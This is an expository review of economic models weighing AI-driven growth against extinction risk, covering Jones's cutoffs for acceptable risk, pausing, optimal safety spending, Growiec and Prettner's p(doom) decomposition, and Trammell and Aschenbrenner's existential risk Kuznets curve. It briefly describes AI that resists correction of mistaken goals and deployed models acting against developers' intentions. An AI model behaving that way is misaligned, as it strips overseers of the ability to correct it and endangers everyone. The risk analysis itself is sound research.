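where ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead, which counts as zero. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, a v of 6 requires ū = 7, so utility is 7 − 1/c. An average American is at 6 and an infinitely rich one would be at 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore improve life by only a sixth, and nobody should accept more than a 1 in 7 chance of death to get it. Logarithmic utility has no such ceiling. Each doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to today's 6, and the tenth doubling adds as much as the first, so the planner has a reason to keep going.

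Jones (2025) illustrates the intuition with television sets in the October slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. People who already own three flat screens have little use for a fourth and would benefit more from extra years to enjoy what they have.

By the same logic, richer people should accept less risk. With γ = 2, someone on half the average American consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times their own yearly consumption, and would switch on an AI that produced 10 percent growth at any hazard below 4 percent a year. Someone on twice the average would do so only below 0.8 percent. The very rich people who run AI companies should therefore be the most cautious. If they aren't, they may expect less danger, want something other than consumption, or have an unusually low γ. Jones wonders in the slides whether entrepreneurs are not very risk averse.

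### When AI also lengthens life

Jones's second model has a single decision, between deploying the AI for good and never deploying it. Deployment carries a one-time probability of killing everyone. The planner goes ahead if that probability is below

1 − U0/U1

where U0 is total discounted welfare without AI and U1 is total discounted welfare if the AI succeeds. Like Bostrom's 97 percent limit, this cutoff applies to a choice between now and never, so it is not a launch threshold.

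Welfare now depends on how fast the population grows, so the effective discount rate is ρ − b + m, the discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Jones sets ρ − b at 1 percent and m at 1 percent, which means a life expectancy of 100 years, and assumes 2 percent growth without AI. He then assumes AI halves the death rate. In the most extreme case, AI also makes consumption infinite immediately, which economists call a singularity.

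| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Singularity | Singularity, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For γ of 2 or 3, moving from fast growth to infinite consumption barely changes the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk, while halving the death rate raises it several times. This is because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones says that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". A given risk of death reduces a person's chance of survival by the same amount whether it comes from cancer or AI.

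Longer life accounts for almost all of the 27 to 30 percent. Halving deaths lowers the combined rate of discounting and dying from 2 to 1.5 percent, so a constant stream of welfare becomes worth 67 years instead of 50. That increase alone justifies a 25 percent risk. A selfish person who discounts at 1 percent would accept the same risk, so the result doesn't depend on counting future people.

This result depends on AI being the only way to live longer. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate anyway, the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth drops from 29 percent to about 4 percent. Bostrom's case for a quick launch has the same weakness.

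The discount rate made no difference in the first model, but here the direction of its effect depends on whether AI lowers mortality. If AI brings only wealth, a more patient planner accepts less risk, because they give more weight to the future that extinction would end. When Jones lowers ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, the singularity cutoff for γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and it would approach zero as the overall discount rate did. If AI also halves deaths, the same change raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent.

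The 91 percent comes mainly from population growth. With a fixed birth rate, longer lives make the population grow faster forever, and at these settings it grows almost fast enough to cancel the discounting. Jones checks this with an example in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans then doubles the population, and a planner who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. That is a large drop from 91 percent, though the direction of the result doesn't change and Jones concludes that the population assumption isn't important.

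Jones acknowledges that his models leave out safety work that could make waiting worthwhile, and that in them a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Most people would probably think the chance of extinction is worse and want lower cutoffs for acceptable risk.

### Ordinary growth and the option to pause

In Jones's first model, growth stops when the AI is switched off. Tom Houlden's forum post for effective altruists, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024), instead lets the economy grow at 2 percent a year without AI. Houlden also spreads the risk over the years the AI runs. With γ close to 1, AI growth of 10 percent a year and a hazard of 1 percent a year, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from 31 to 14 percent.

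Discounting matters again under these assumptions. With logarithmic utility and ordinary growth at rate g0, a little algebra turns the stopping condition into

v(c) = (g − g0)/h − g0/ρ

With the same growth rates and hazard, the planner runs the AI for 16 years at a discount rate of 5 percent and for 10 years at 2 percent. At 1 percent or below, the planner never switches it on. A patient society can wait for slower growth to make it rich, so it has less reason to risk extinction.

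Houlden then adds a pause for safety research, assuming AI growth of 30 percent and an initial hazard of 1 percent a year. He finds that a six-month pause that cuts the hazard by 5 or 10 percent raises the value of the future by at most 3.27 percent, but in most cases lowers it slightly because growth comes later. If the planner can choose the pause's length, he finds pausing worthwhile only if safety improves quickly and either γ or the discount rate is low. Two of the best pauses last 5 years, which lowers the hazard to 0.6 percent, and 13 years, which lowers it to 0.27 percent.

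In August 2025 Houlden added a correction saying that his code for choosing a pause had stopped at a local optimum, the best pause among similar ones, and missed better pauses. He left the old table in place and linked to new code, which finds that pausing is best in cases where the table shows no pause.

The error affects the conclusion. Under Houlden's stated assumptions (γ = 2, a discount rate of 2 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year), the best pause is about 14 years, which cuts the total risk from 2.4 to 1.5 percent. Even a six-month pause that lowers the hazard by 5 percent is slightly better than no pause. So high curvature, which limits what people gain from rapid growth, is not an argument against pausing.

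### How much to spend on safety

A society that is going to build AI anyway can still pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derives a rule for the share of GDP, s, that it should spend:

s/(1 − s) = η × p × V

Here η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1 percent rise in spending, p is the probability of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and annual consumption is $56,000, V is about 180. With p at 1 percent and η at a cautious 0.01, the right side is 1.8 percent.

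The full model assumes a 1 percent risk that arrives in ten years. Money can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Jones finds it optimal to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. The share falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is only 0.5 percent, and rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Across 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, the average is 8.1 percent of GDP. Spending nothing is optimal in about a third of the runs, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it, and spending at least 1 percent of GDP is optimal in 65 percent.

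These shares look too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs each person about $88,000, if GDP equals consumption as it does in the model. This lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The likely cause is that the model measures the value of life in single years of consumption but compares it with ten years of spending. If all ten years count as a cost, the best level of spending in the main case is zero until the risk reaches about 2.4 percent, and about 8 percent of GDP when the risk is 5 percent. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, so anyone who believes those estimates can still easily defend heavy spending.

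A simpler test of whether to spend money on reducing the risk needs no model. In his slides, Jones says it would be easy to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of American GDP. That is about $300 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers each American's chance of dying by at least 3 in 100,000.

Impatience has little effect on this calculation. Jones discounts at 1 percent a year, which reduces the value of surviving a danger ten years away by only about a tenth. In his main case, he gives future generations no weight. People who care only about themselves therefore have a reason to pay for safety. An AI company has much less reason to, because it doesn't bear most of the risk it creates.

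### When the best choice is not to build

Two economists from Warsaw and Vienna reach far more cautious conclusions than Jones. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a revision of a 2025 paper, study transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people. They think that growth can explode only if AI also takes over the important decisions, since slow human decision-making would otherwise hold it back. Extinction can then follow in two ways. The AI may have the wrong goals from the start, or it may start with good goals and resist correction when they later prove mistaken. AI that accepts such correction is called corrigible. The total probability of doom is

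p(doom) = p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4

where p1 is the chance that such AI arrives, p2 that it then takes over, p3 that its goals are wrong from the start, and p4 that it is not corrigible. If all four are 50 percent, p(doom) is 19 percent.

In their main case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent, and AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. Their planner would build it only under strict conditions:

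- if any extinction would happen at once, its probability must be below 0.28 percent
- if extinction is certain but comes later, it must be at least 196 years away
- if uncorrectable AI would kill everyone after 50 years, and there is also a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction, the chance that the AI is uncorrectable must be below 1.2 percent

In some cases the planner should not build at all. If the extinction hazard keeps rising with consumption and nobody acts to reduce it, a planner with γ of 1.5 or 2 refuses unless the link between consumption and the hazard is almost exactly zero. With γ = 2, the same 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction is also enough to make the planner refuse, even without any later danger.

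This planner accepts an extinction risk of 0.28 percent, while Jones's accepts several percent. Most of the gap comes from how much each values a year of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, but their results imply a starting level of about 47,000, which looks more like dollars a year. At γ = 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 for Jones. With Jones's value, the limit in their main case rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Someone might still defend the lower limit by arguing that extinction is worse than the sum of individual deaths, but Growiec and Prettner don't derive it from that argument.

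They also calculate that, with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up as much as 87.5 percent of consumption every year to eliminate a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This figure is less sensitive to the starting level, and would still be about 80 percent with Jones's value of life. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because consumption grows at 30 percent a year in this scenario, so within seven years the remaining eighth would be more than people consume today.

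Discounting pulls in different directions here too. The table gives the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction when AI raises growth to 30 percent.

| Discount rate | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% |

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, but their results support this only when γ is 1 or less. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the gain in utility from AI keeps growing over time, so patient people value it more. With γ at 1.5, utility has an upper limit. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to it, and AI mainly gets them there sooner, which matters most to impatient people. So if γ is above 1 and AI brings wealth without longer life, impatience increases the risk a planner will take.

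The people who decide how much extinction risk to accept may be less cautious than the planner in growth models. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to make this decision, and think these leaders' careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk.

### Whether fear of extinction weakens the motive to prevent it

So far the discount rate has been a given. In a companion paper, Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that the danger of extinction itself raises it. Suppose everyone has a chance m of dying each year, and humanity has a chance M of going extinct. A selfish person gives next year's welfare a weight of

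(1 − M)(1 − m)

and doesn't care which of the two risks is the cause of death. Someone who cares about their descendants, in a population of constant size, uses a weight of 1 − M. Their own death matters less because their children carry on, but no number of children protects a family against extinction. The discount rate therefore includes the whole extinction hazard under every kind of altruism they consider. Nicholas Stern used the same idea when he set his rate for climate policy.

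They derive a paradox from this. People who come to believe that extinction is more likely become more impatient, invest less in the future, and so do less to prevent extinction.

To test this, suppose people discount at 1 percent a year for reasons other than extinction risk, and add the extinction hazard h to that rate. A steady stream of one unit of welfare a year is then worth 1/(0.01 + h). The table compares three things they might give up welfare to get.

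| Extinction hazard per year | 100 units of benefit in 50 years, worth today | Gain from halving the hazard | Gain from cutting it by 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 37 | 16.7 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 7.6 | 0.04 |

The argument works for the first kind of investment, such as a sea wall or a pension, which doesn't reduce extinction risk. It also works when safety measures remove a small fixed amount from a large permanent hazard, because the remaining hazard will probably kill everyone anyway. But a measure that halves the hazard is worth about four times as much when the hazard is 1 percent as when it is 0.1 percent. Its value falls again only at very high hazards.

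The paradox is weakest for a single dangerous step such as launching a superintelligence. A one-percentage-point cut in the probability that the launch kills everyone saves 1 percent of the value of the future, whether the probability falls from 50 to 49 percent or from 2 to 1 percent.

Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe that a measure will lower the risk. This exception is large, because nobody would pay for a safety measure they expected to fail. They also use the paradox to explain why the world neglects extinction risk, but they observe that politicians behave as if the risk were zero. If politicians ignore the risk, it can't be making them impatient, so the neglect needs another explanation.

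The mechanism could still affect how quickly people build AI. In Jones's singularity case with γ = 2 and no gain in lifespan, an extra extinction hazard of 2 percent a year from other sources would raise the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 9.5 percent. If people also believed that AI would end that hazard, they would accept a risk of up to 55 percent. But 2 percent a year is far above the usual estimates for dangers other than AI. Growiec and Prettner cite figures implying that humanity could expect to last at least a few thousand years even with nuclear and biological weapons, which puts the hazard below 0.1 percent a year. If AI would not end it, a hazard that small would barely raise the acceptable risk above 7.1 percent. The effect would be much larger for a developer who expects a rival's AI to kill everyone within a few decades.

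## Why faster growth could lower cumulative existential risk

In Jones's models, society accepts danger to grow faster, and it can end the danger by switching the AI off. Switching it off brings safety only if the world without AI is safe. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens could kill people even if nobody invents anything new, so a society that stops growing still faces risk. If growth brings better protection, or makes people rich enough to want more of it, a society that grows quickly may spend fewer years in danger.

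The astronomer Carl Sagan called these years the "time of perils", when a civilization can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Aschenbrenner (2019), then at Columbia University, built a growth model around this idea in *Existential Risk and Growth*. A later version (Aschenbrenner, 2020) concluded that faster growth raises the risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, he wrote more bluntly that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

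Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell then rebuilt the model in a December 2024 draft, again titled *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), and released a newer version under the same title a year later (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025). The newer version finds that the rate of technological growth that makes catastrophe least likely is usually above zero and may well be high. Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, so there is no trade-off between them. The derivations below come from the 2024 draft.

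### Moving faster through the same dangers

Suppose for now that nobody can do anything about safety, and that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. This is state risk, which lasts as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. Cumulative risk H adds up the hazard over time. But technology passes through each level once on its way up, so the same total can be added up level by level:

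H = ∫ h(A_t) dt = ∫ h(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Here h(A) is the hazard rate at level A, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances through that level, so 1/Ȧ is the time the world spends there. Doubling the speed halves both that time and the risk from that level.

An invented example shows the effect:

| Stretch of technology | Hazard rate | Years at normal speed | Cumulative risk | Cumulative risk at double speed |
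|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| The most dangerous | 0.3% | 50 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Safer | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Safe from then on | 0 | no limit | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Faster growth raises the chance of survival from 78 to 88 percent. It helps most in the middle period, when the hazard rate is highest. People living at the time might well think it reckless, because the dangerous technology arrives sooner and the hazard rate climbs faster.

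If instead the last stretch is not quite safe, and the hazard stays at 0.01 percent a year forever, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. Skipping some dangerous years subtracts only a finite amount from that infinite total, so catastrophe remains certain. A temporary acceleration can therefore lower the probability of catastrophe or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it.

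A permanent acceleration can lower cumulative risk further. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves each time the level of technology, A, doubles. If technology improves by the same fixed amount every year, the hazard falls so slowly that cumulative risk still grows without limit. But with technology growing by 2 percent a year, cumulative risk adds up to only 0.05, which gives humanity a 95 percent chance of never destroying itself.

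Permanent stagnation, the opposite case, holds the hazard at its present level, so catastrophe eventually comes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. The hazard was probably lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again. If such shocks kept recurring, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

The same accounting applies to AI systems already in use. In Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a deployed model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it operates, so slower progress adds months of danger at each level of capability. (Transition risk, which comes from the step to a stronger model, behaves differently.)

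This reasoning has a large gap because it shows that speed helps if the hazard is going to fall, but not that the hazard is likely to fall. It also applies only when protective technologies speed up as much as dangerous ones.

### A planner who can pay for safety

Aschenbrenner tried to fill the gap with economic models. In the first, workers and scientists either produce consumption goods or work on safety. The hazard rises with total consumption and falls with total safety output. If a fixed share of people works on safety, the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. When consumption adds to the hazard faster than safety work reduces it, the hazard grows until catastrophe is certain.

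But the share of people working on safety need not stay fixed. As in Jones's models, people come to value staying alive more, relative to extra consumption, as they get richer, so society moves workers and scientists into safety. Aschenbrenner's decision-maker does this despite being selfish and impatient, so the shift requires no particular concern for future generations. However, if the danger grows too quickly with the size of the economy and research gets harder too fast, no allocation of people prevents the catastrophe.

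The 2024 draft reduces this to one choice. Technology A sets the most that people could consume, and grows at a steady rate g. A planner picks the fraction x of it that they do consume, so C = Ax. The rest goes on safety, either as spending (on detecting pandemics, for example) or as production lost because dangerous methods are banned. The hazard rate is

h = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

- δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of danger (the bar distinguishes it from δ, pure time preference)
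- α says how dangerous technology is: if x stays the same, 1 percent more technology raises the hazard by about α percent
- β says how well safety measures work: a 1 percent cut in x lowers the hazard by about β percent

With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard if people consume everything they can. If they keep consuming only what they did before, x falls to one half and the last term to one quarter, so the hazard falls to half its original level. This works whenever β is greater than α, which the model assumes. If β were smaller, lowering the hazard would require consumption to shrink toward zero, and the speed of growth would not affect whether a catastrophe occurred.

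The model also assumes that β is above 1, which means diminishing returns to safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner support this with an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over ten years would cut existential risk in that decade from 1.85 percent to at most 1.75 percent. That implies a β of at least 87. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses 2, so it may greatly overstate the cost of safety.

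### The existential risk Kuznets curve

The planner discounts the future at rate ρ and weighs two things. Raising x by 1 percent gives people 1 percent more to consume, which is worth C^(1−γ) per percentage point. It also raises the hazard by β percent, and so puts a little more of the future at risk. If F is the expected discounted value of civilization's future, the planner should stop raising x when

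C^(1−γ) = β × h × F

At first the left side is larger even when people consume everything, because they are poor enough that extra consumption matters a lot, and the hazard is low. The planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises at α times the growth rate of technology. With growth, the hazard and the value of the future rise while the benefit of extra consumption falls (if γ is above 1), so the two sides slowly become equal. From then on the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption, and the hazard falls.

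This rise and fall in risk is called the existential risk Kuznets curve. It is named after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution grows as a country industrializes and then shrinks once its citizens are rich enough to care about clean air.

Solving the condition for the hazard gives

h = C^(1−γ) / (β × F)

so the long-run hazard depends on how F changes as people get richer. That in turn depends on γ:

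| γ | Benefit of 1% more consumption | Value of the future, F | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of never destroying ourselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | keeps growing | grows at the same rate | settles at a constant | zero |
| Exactly 1 | constant | grows in a straight line | falls in proportion to 1/t | zero |
| Above 1 | shrinks toward zero | approaches a ceiling | falls exponentially | above zero |

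When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, as in Jones's models, so the value of the future cannot exceed 1/(ρ(γ − 1)). The benefit of extra consumption keeps shrinking, so the planner keeps putting more resources into safety. Consumption eventually grows at the rate g(β − α)/(β + γ − 1), and the hazard falls at (γ − 1) times that rate.

When γ is below 1, extra consumption stays valuable enough that the planner always tolerates some fixed level of danger. When γ = 1, the hazard falls toward zero, but only in proportion to 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all future years is infinite, so catastrophe is still certain in the end. With α = 1, β = 2 and both growth and the discount rate at 2 percent, the chance of having survived halves, in the long run, each time the age of the modern world doubles.

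Growth must also be fast enough. With the same settings and γ = 1.5, catastrophe would be certain even with the planner in charge if technology improved more slowly than the fifth power of time, because people would not become rich quickly enough. Exponential growth at any positive rate is fast enough.

### A ten-year leap forward

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation begins in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers became possible, and treats the 75th year as the present. They use the settings just described and choose the remaining numbers so that the hazard today is about 0.1 percent a year. The hazard peaks around the 100th year, when the planner starts paying for safety. Humanity's chance of never destroying itself is about 65 percent.

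They then let technology jump ahead today by 22 percent, the equivalent of ten years of growth. This cuts ten years out of the hazard curve. Over those years the hazard would have risen from 0.1 percent at 2 percent a year, so cumulative risk falls by

0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt ≈ 0.011

and the chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. All of the gain comes from the skipped years. The planner isn't yet spending anything on safety, so the prospect of a richer future has no effect on policy during the jump.

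The leap raises cumulative risk for roughly the first century and lowers it only after that, which matters to anyone alive now. Solving the model year by year shows the risk of catastrophe over the next 40 years rising from about 5.9 to 6.3 percent, because the leap moves people closer to the peak. On the impersonal view, the leap is still worthwhile. On the person-affecting view, it makes people less safe, so any case for it has to rest on higher consumption or longer life. In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of Aschenbrenner's first paper raised a similar point, asking why so many of the graphs covered hundreds of years when discussions of AI risk mostly concern the next 20 to 100.

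If AI permanently raised growth from 2 to 20 percent a year and changed nothing else, cumulative risk would fall by at least nine tenths, and the chance of survival would be at least 96 percent. This is the most tempting version of the argument for AI companies, and it assumes that the AI adds no danger of its own.

In the same example, halting technology for ten years at today's hazard would raise cumulative risk by 0.01 and lower the chance of survival by about 0.65 percentage points. The cumulative risk still to come is about 0.43, so the pause would offset the risk it adds if people used it to remove a little over 2 percent of that total. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, told executives that the 2025 version shows risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." That holds only if nothing is achieved during the wait to reduce the risk.

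In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth lowers risk partly because it brings severe regulation sooner. They caution that people who object to heavy regulation of AI, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, therefore can't cite the model in support.

In the thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter raised a different objection, that if risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high, it might be better not to climb the curve at all. The formal reply is that any constant hazard eventually ends in catastrophe, but that may take a very long time. If the hazard froze at 0.01 percent a year, people would be safer than on the simulated path for more than 4,000 years. Even at today's assumed 0.1 percent, they would be safer for nearly three centuries. So the claim that stagnation is fatal should mainly persuade people who care about the very distant future. The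 commenter's argument, however, supports only a permanent halt, because after a temporary one the rise in risk would still lie ahead.

If γ is below 1, stopping growth early can be better even in the long run. Catastrophe is then certain at any speed, but a world that stops while its technology is fairly harmless may last much longer on average. With γ = 0.9 and the other settings unchanged, continued growth leads to a permanent hazard of 0.1 percent a year, four times the hazard at the start of the simulation. At that rate, expected survival is about a thousand years.

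### Growth as a substitute for patience

People who worry about the distant future usually argue for a lower discount rate (ρ), as Stern did over climate policy and Parfit did in philosophy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that greater wealth pushes safety policy in the same direction. A planner with a lower ρ values the future more and gives up more consumption to protect it. A richer planner also gives up more, because losing a given amount matters less to them. They conclude that even temporary stagnation could do long-term damage comparable to a permanent loss of concern for the future.

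How good a substitute growth is depends on the numbers. Late in the model, multiplying technology by m multiplies the hazard at every later date by

m^(−(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1))

while dividing the discount rate by m multiplies it by

m^(−β/(β + γ − 1))

With their settings, the exponents are −0.2 and −0.8. Doubling technology lowers the hazard by 13 percent, and halving the discount rate lowers it by 43 percent. To match a cut in ρ from 2 to 1 percent, technology would have to grow sixteenfold, which takes 139 years at 2 percent a year. With the same α and β, doubling technology would lower the hazard as much as halving the discount rate only if γ were 3. For any α and β, growth can't have the larger effect unless γ is above 2.

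Patience has an even larger advantage today, before the planner has begun to spend on safety. The ten-year leap multiplied technology by 1.22 and added 0.7 percentage points to the chance of survival. Dividing the discount rate by 1.22, to about 1.64 percent, would add about 4 percentage points.

Impatience therefore affects survival in two opposite ways. An impatient society hurries toward wealth, so it spends less time at each dangerous level, but it also spends less on safety while there. With these settings, cutting safety by a given proportion does several times more harm than raising technology by the same proportion does good. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly concludes from this family of models that, although getting rich sooner may mean fewer years of danger, safety deserves more weight than faster growth, other things being equal.

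### Is γ above 1?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call 1.5 a central estimate of γ from macroeconomics and cite work by Robert Hall, Deborah Lucas and Raj Chetty. Values between 1 and 2 are common. But logarithmic utility, γ = 1, is also a standard choice, and in this model it makes survival impossible. Chetty's paper gives only limited support for 1.5, because he uses data on how much people choose to work to argue that γ can't be far above 1, and he sets an upper limit of about 2.

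The exact value matters even above the threshold. Keeping all the other settings the same, the chance of survival from today onward is roughly:

| γ | Year the hazard peaks | Chance of never destroying ourselves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2070 | 21% |
| 1.5 | 2049 | 65% |
| 2 | 2028 | 84% |

Researchers could check the model by measuring how the price people put on their lives changes with income. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is worth 4 years of consumption today and would be worth about 6.5 after consumption doubled. In money, the price people put on their lives should therefore more than triple when their incomes double. If it only doubled, that would suggest a γ close to 1.

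Economists estimate γ from people's choices among ordinary jobs, investments and levels of spending. These estimates can't settle what happens centuries from now, because the survival result depends on how much people would value extra consumption when they were hundreds or thousands of times richer. New goods, or medicines that lengthen life, could keep extra wealth valuable for much longer than the formula implies.

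### Whether the perils will end

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts there is any good reason to expect a time of perils followed by safety. Thorstad (2022), *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, challenges the common pairing of two beliefs, that existential risk this century is high, say 20 percent, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. If the risk stayed at 20 percent in every century, humanity could expect only about four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth only a tenth of one century of human life, because something else would probably kill everyone soon afterwards.

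The two beliefs fit together only if the danger is brief and the world becomes extremely safe afterwards. If a risk of 20 percent per century lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1 percent, the same cut is worth 16 centuries, but it is worth less than half a century if the high risk lasts twenty. A later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, compares two people who each have a 20 percent daily chance of dying. One who faces this for a weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, while one who faces it for a year will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

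Thorstad then asks why the danger should be brief. Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how. Because many countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people, greater unity between nations, for example, could raise a government's incentive to prevent extinction perhaps twentyfold, much less than the argument needs. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but most of the risk people worry about comes from human activity. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself might end the danger.

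He thinks the Kuznets curve is probably the best argument available, but he has two main objections to Aschenbrenner's version. The first is that consumption drives the risk in that model, while the people most worried about extinction fear AI and engineered diseases, which become more dangerous as technology improves. Technology can't simply replace consumption in the equations, because it is an input to both consumption and safety. The second is that moving scientists into safety research may create new dangers. For example, somebody could use a system for deflecting asteroids to steer one toward Earth, and Ord and others think that makes it too risky to develop.

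Thorstad also objects that the model assumes society divides its resources optimally. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country would rather let others pay for it, and elected politicians want quick results.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that he was criticizing an earlier draft and that they believe the newer model is robust to his criticism. The newer model does answer part of it, because technology raises the risk directly in the new hazard formula, even when consumption stays the same share of what is possible. They also show that the curve doesn't depend on that exact formula. In another version, a unit of consumption causes a catastrophe only if several independent safeguards all fail, and the hazard eventually falls by 1 percent a year instead of 0.4 percent.

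The reply doesn't address the asteroid example. In the new model, the hazard always falls if people hold consumption fixed while technology improves, because β is greater than α. The model therefore assumes that new technology can protect people more than it endangers them, provided they devote enough of it to safety. Thorstad argues that this may be false for some technologies, and no amount of forgone consumption makes a widely known recipe for a pathogen disappear. The authors' generalized results rest on a similar assumption. The authors also accept that an acceleration could raise the risk if policy is far enough from optimal.

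With the settings of the 2024 simulation, the risk of catastrophe is about 14 percent in the next hundred years, 9 percent in the following century, then 6 percent and 4 percent. It doesn't drop below 1 percent a century until the eighth. This decline gives humanity a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely, so it answers the objection that nobody has given a reason for the danger to end. But it is much slower than Thorstad says his opponents need. Faster growth would shorten it, which is why the argument for acceleration is strongest for someone who already accepts that risk will follow this curve.

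Carl Shulman questioned the link between wealth and safety in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and may keep doing so however much they consume. In the planner's condition, greater wealth makes people safer because they give up consumption that no longer matters much to them. A government that expects a rival to overtake it would give up security by holding back, and security doesn't lose its value as people get richer.

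## Whether that result holds for AI

The newsletter post *AI acceleration* presents Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model as a reason to think that developing AI faster may be safer. But the model describes technology as a whole, and its result depends on three assumptions that could fail for AI: that the danger comes from living with technologies that already exist, that everything affecting safety speeds up together, and that a sensible planner buys more safety as people get richer.

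### Danger from building the next system

Speed reduces state risk by shortening exposure to it, just as running home in the rain keeps a person drier than walking. In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter asked what would happen if the raindrops hung motionless in the air. The runner would then hit the same number of drops as the walker.

Transition risk may be like the motionless drops. Bostrom has compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys civilization. Drawing faster brings the black ball sooner but doesn't change whether it is there. To cover this case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of technological progress, Ȧ, to their formula for the hazard rate:

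h = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

As before, A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep instead of giving it up for safety. The new exponent ζ measures how strongly the hazard depends on speed. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level of technology. With x fixed, the risk from each level is therefore multiplied by 2^(ζ − 1). The last column of the table uses γ = 1.5 and β = 2, and applies once a planner is already giving up consumption for safety.

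| ζ | Yearly hazard at double speed, x fixed | Risk from each level, x fixed | Risk from each level, planner adjusts x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | unchanged | × 0.50 | × 0.50 |
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 0.71 | × 0.54 |
| 1 | × 2 | unchanged | × 0.57 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 | × 0.66 |

Jones's models have a ζ of exactly 1, because doubling both growth and the yearly hazard leaves the total risk the same. The planner may want to stop at some level of technology, but the speed of reaching that level doesn't change the total risk.

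If all the risk comes from new steps, stopping altogether is the safest course. But if the world will eventually take every step and ζ is 1, going slowly doesn't reduce the risk unless people use the extra time to make the steps safer. Gan likewise treats the danger of training a stronger AI model as depending on how far capabilities advance, not how fast, so a slowdown leaves it unchanged.

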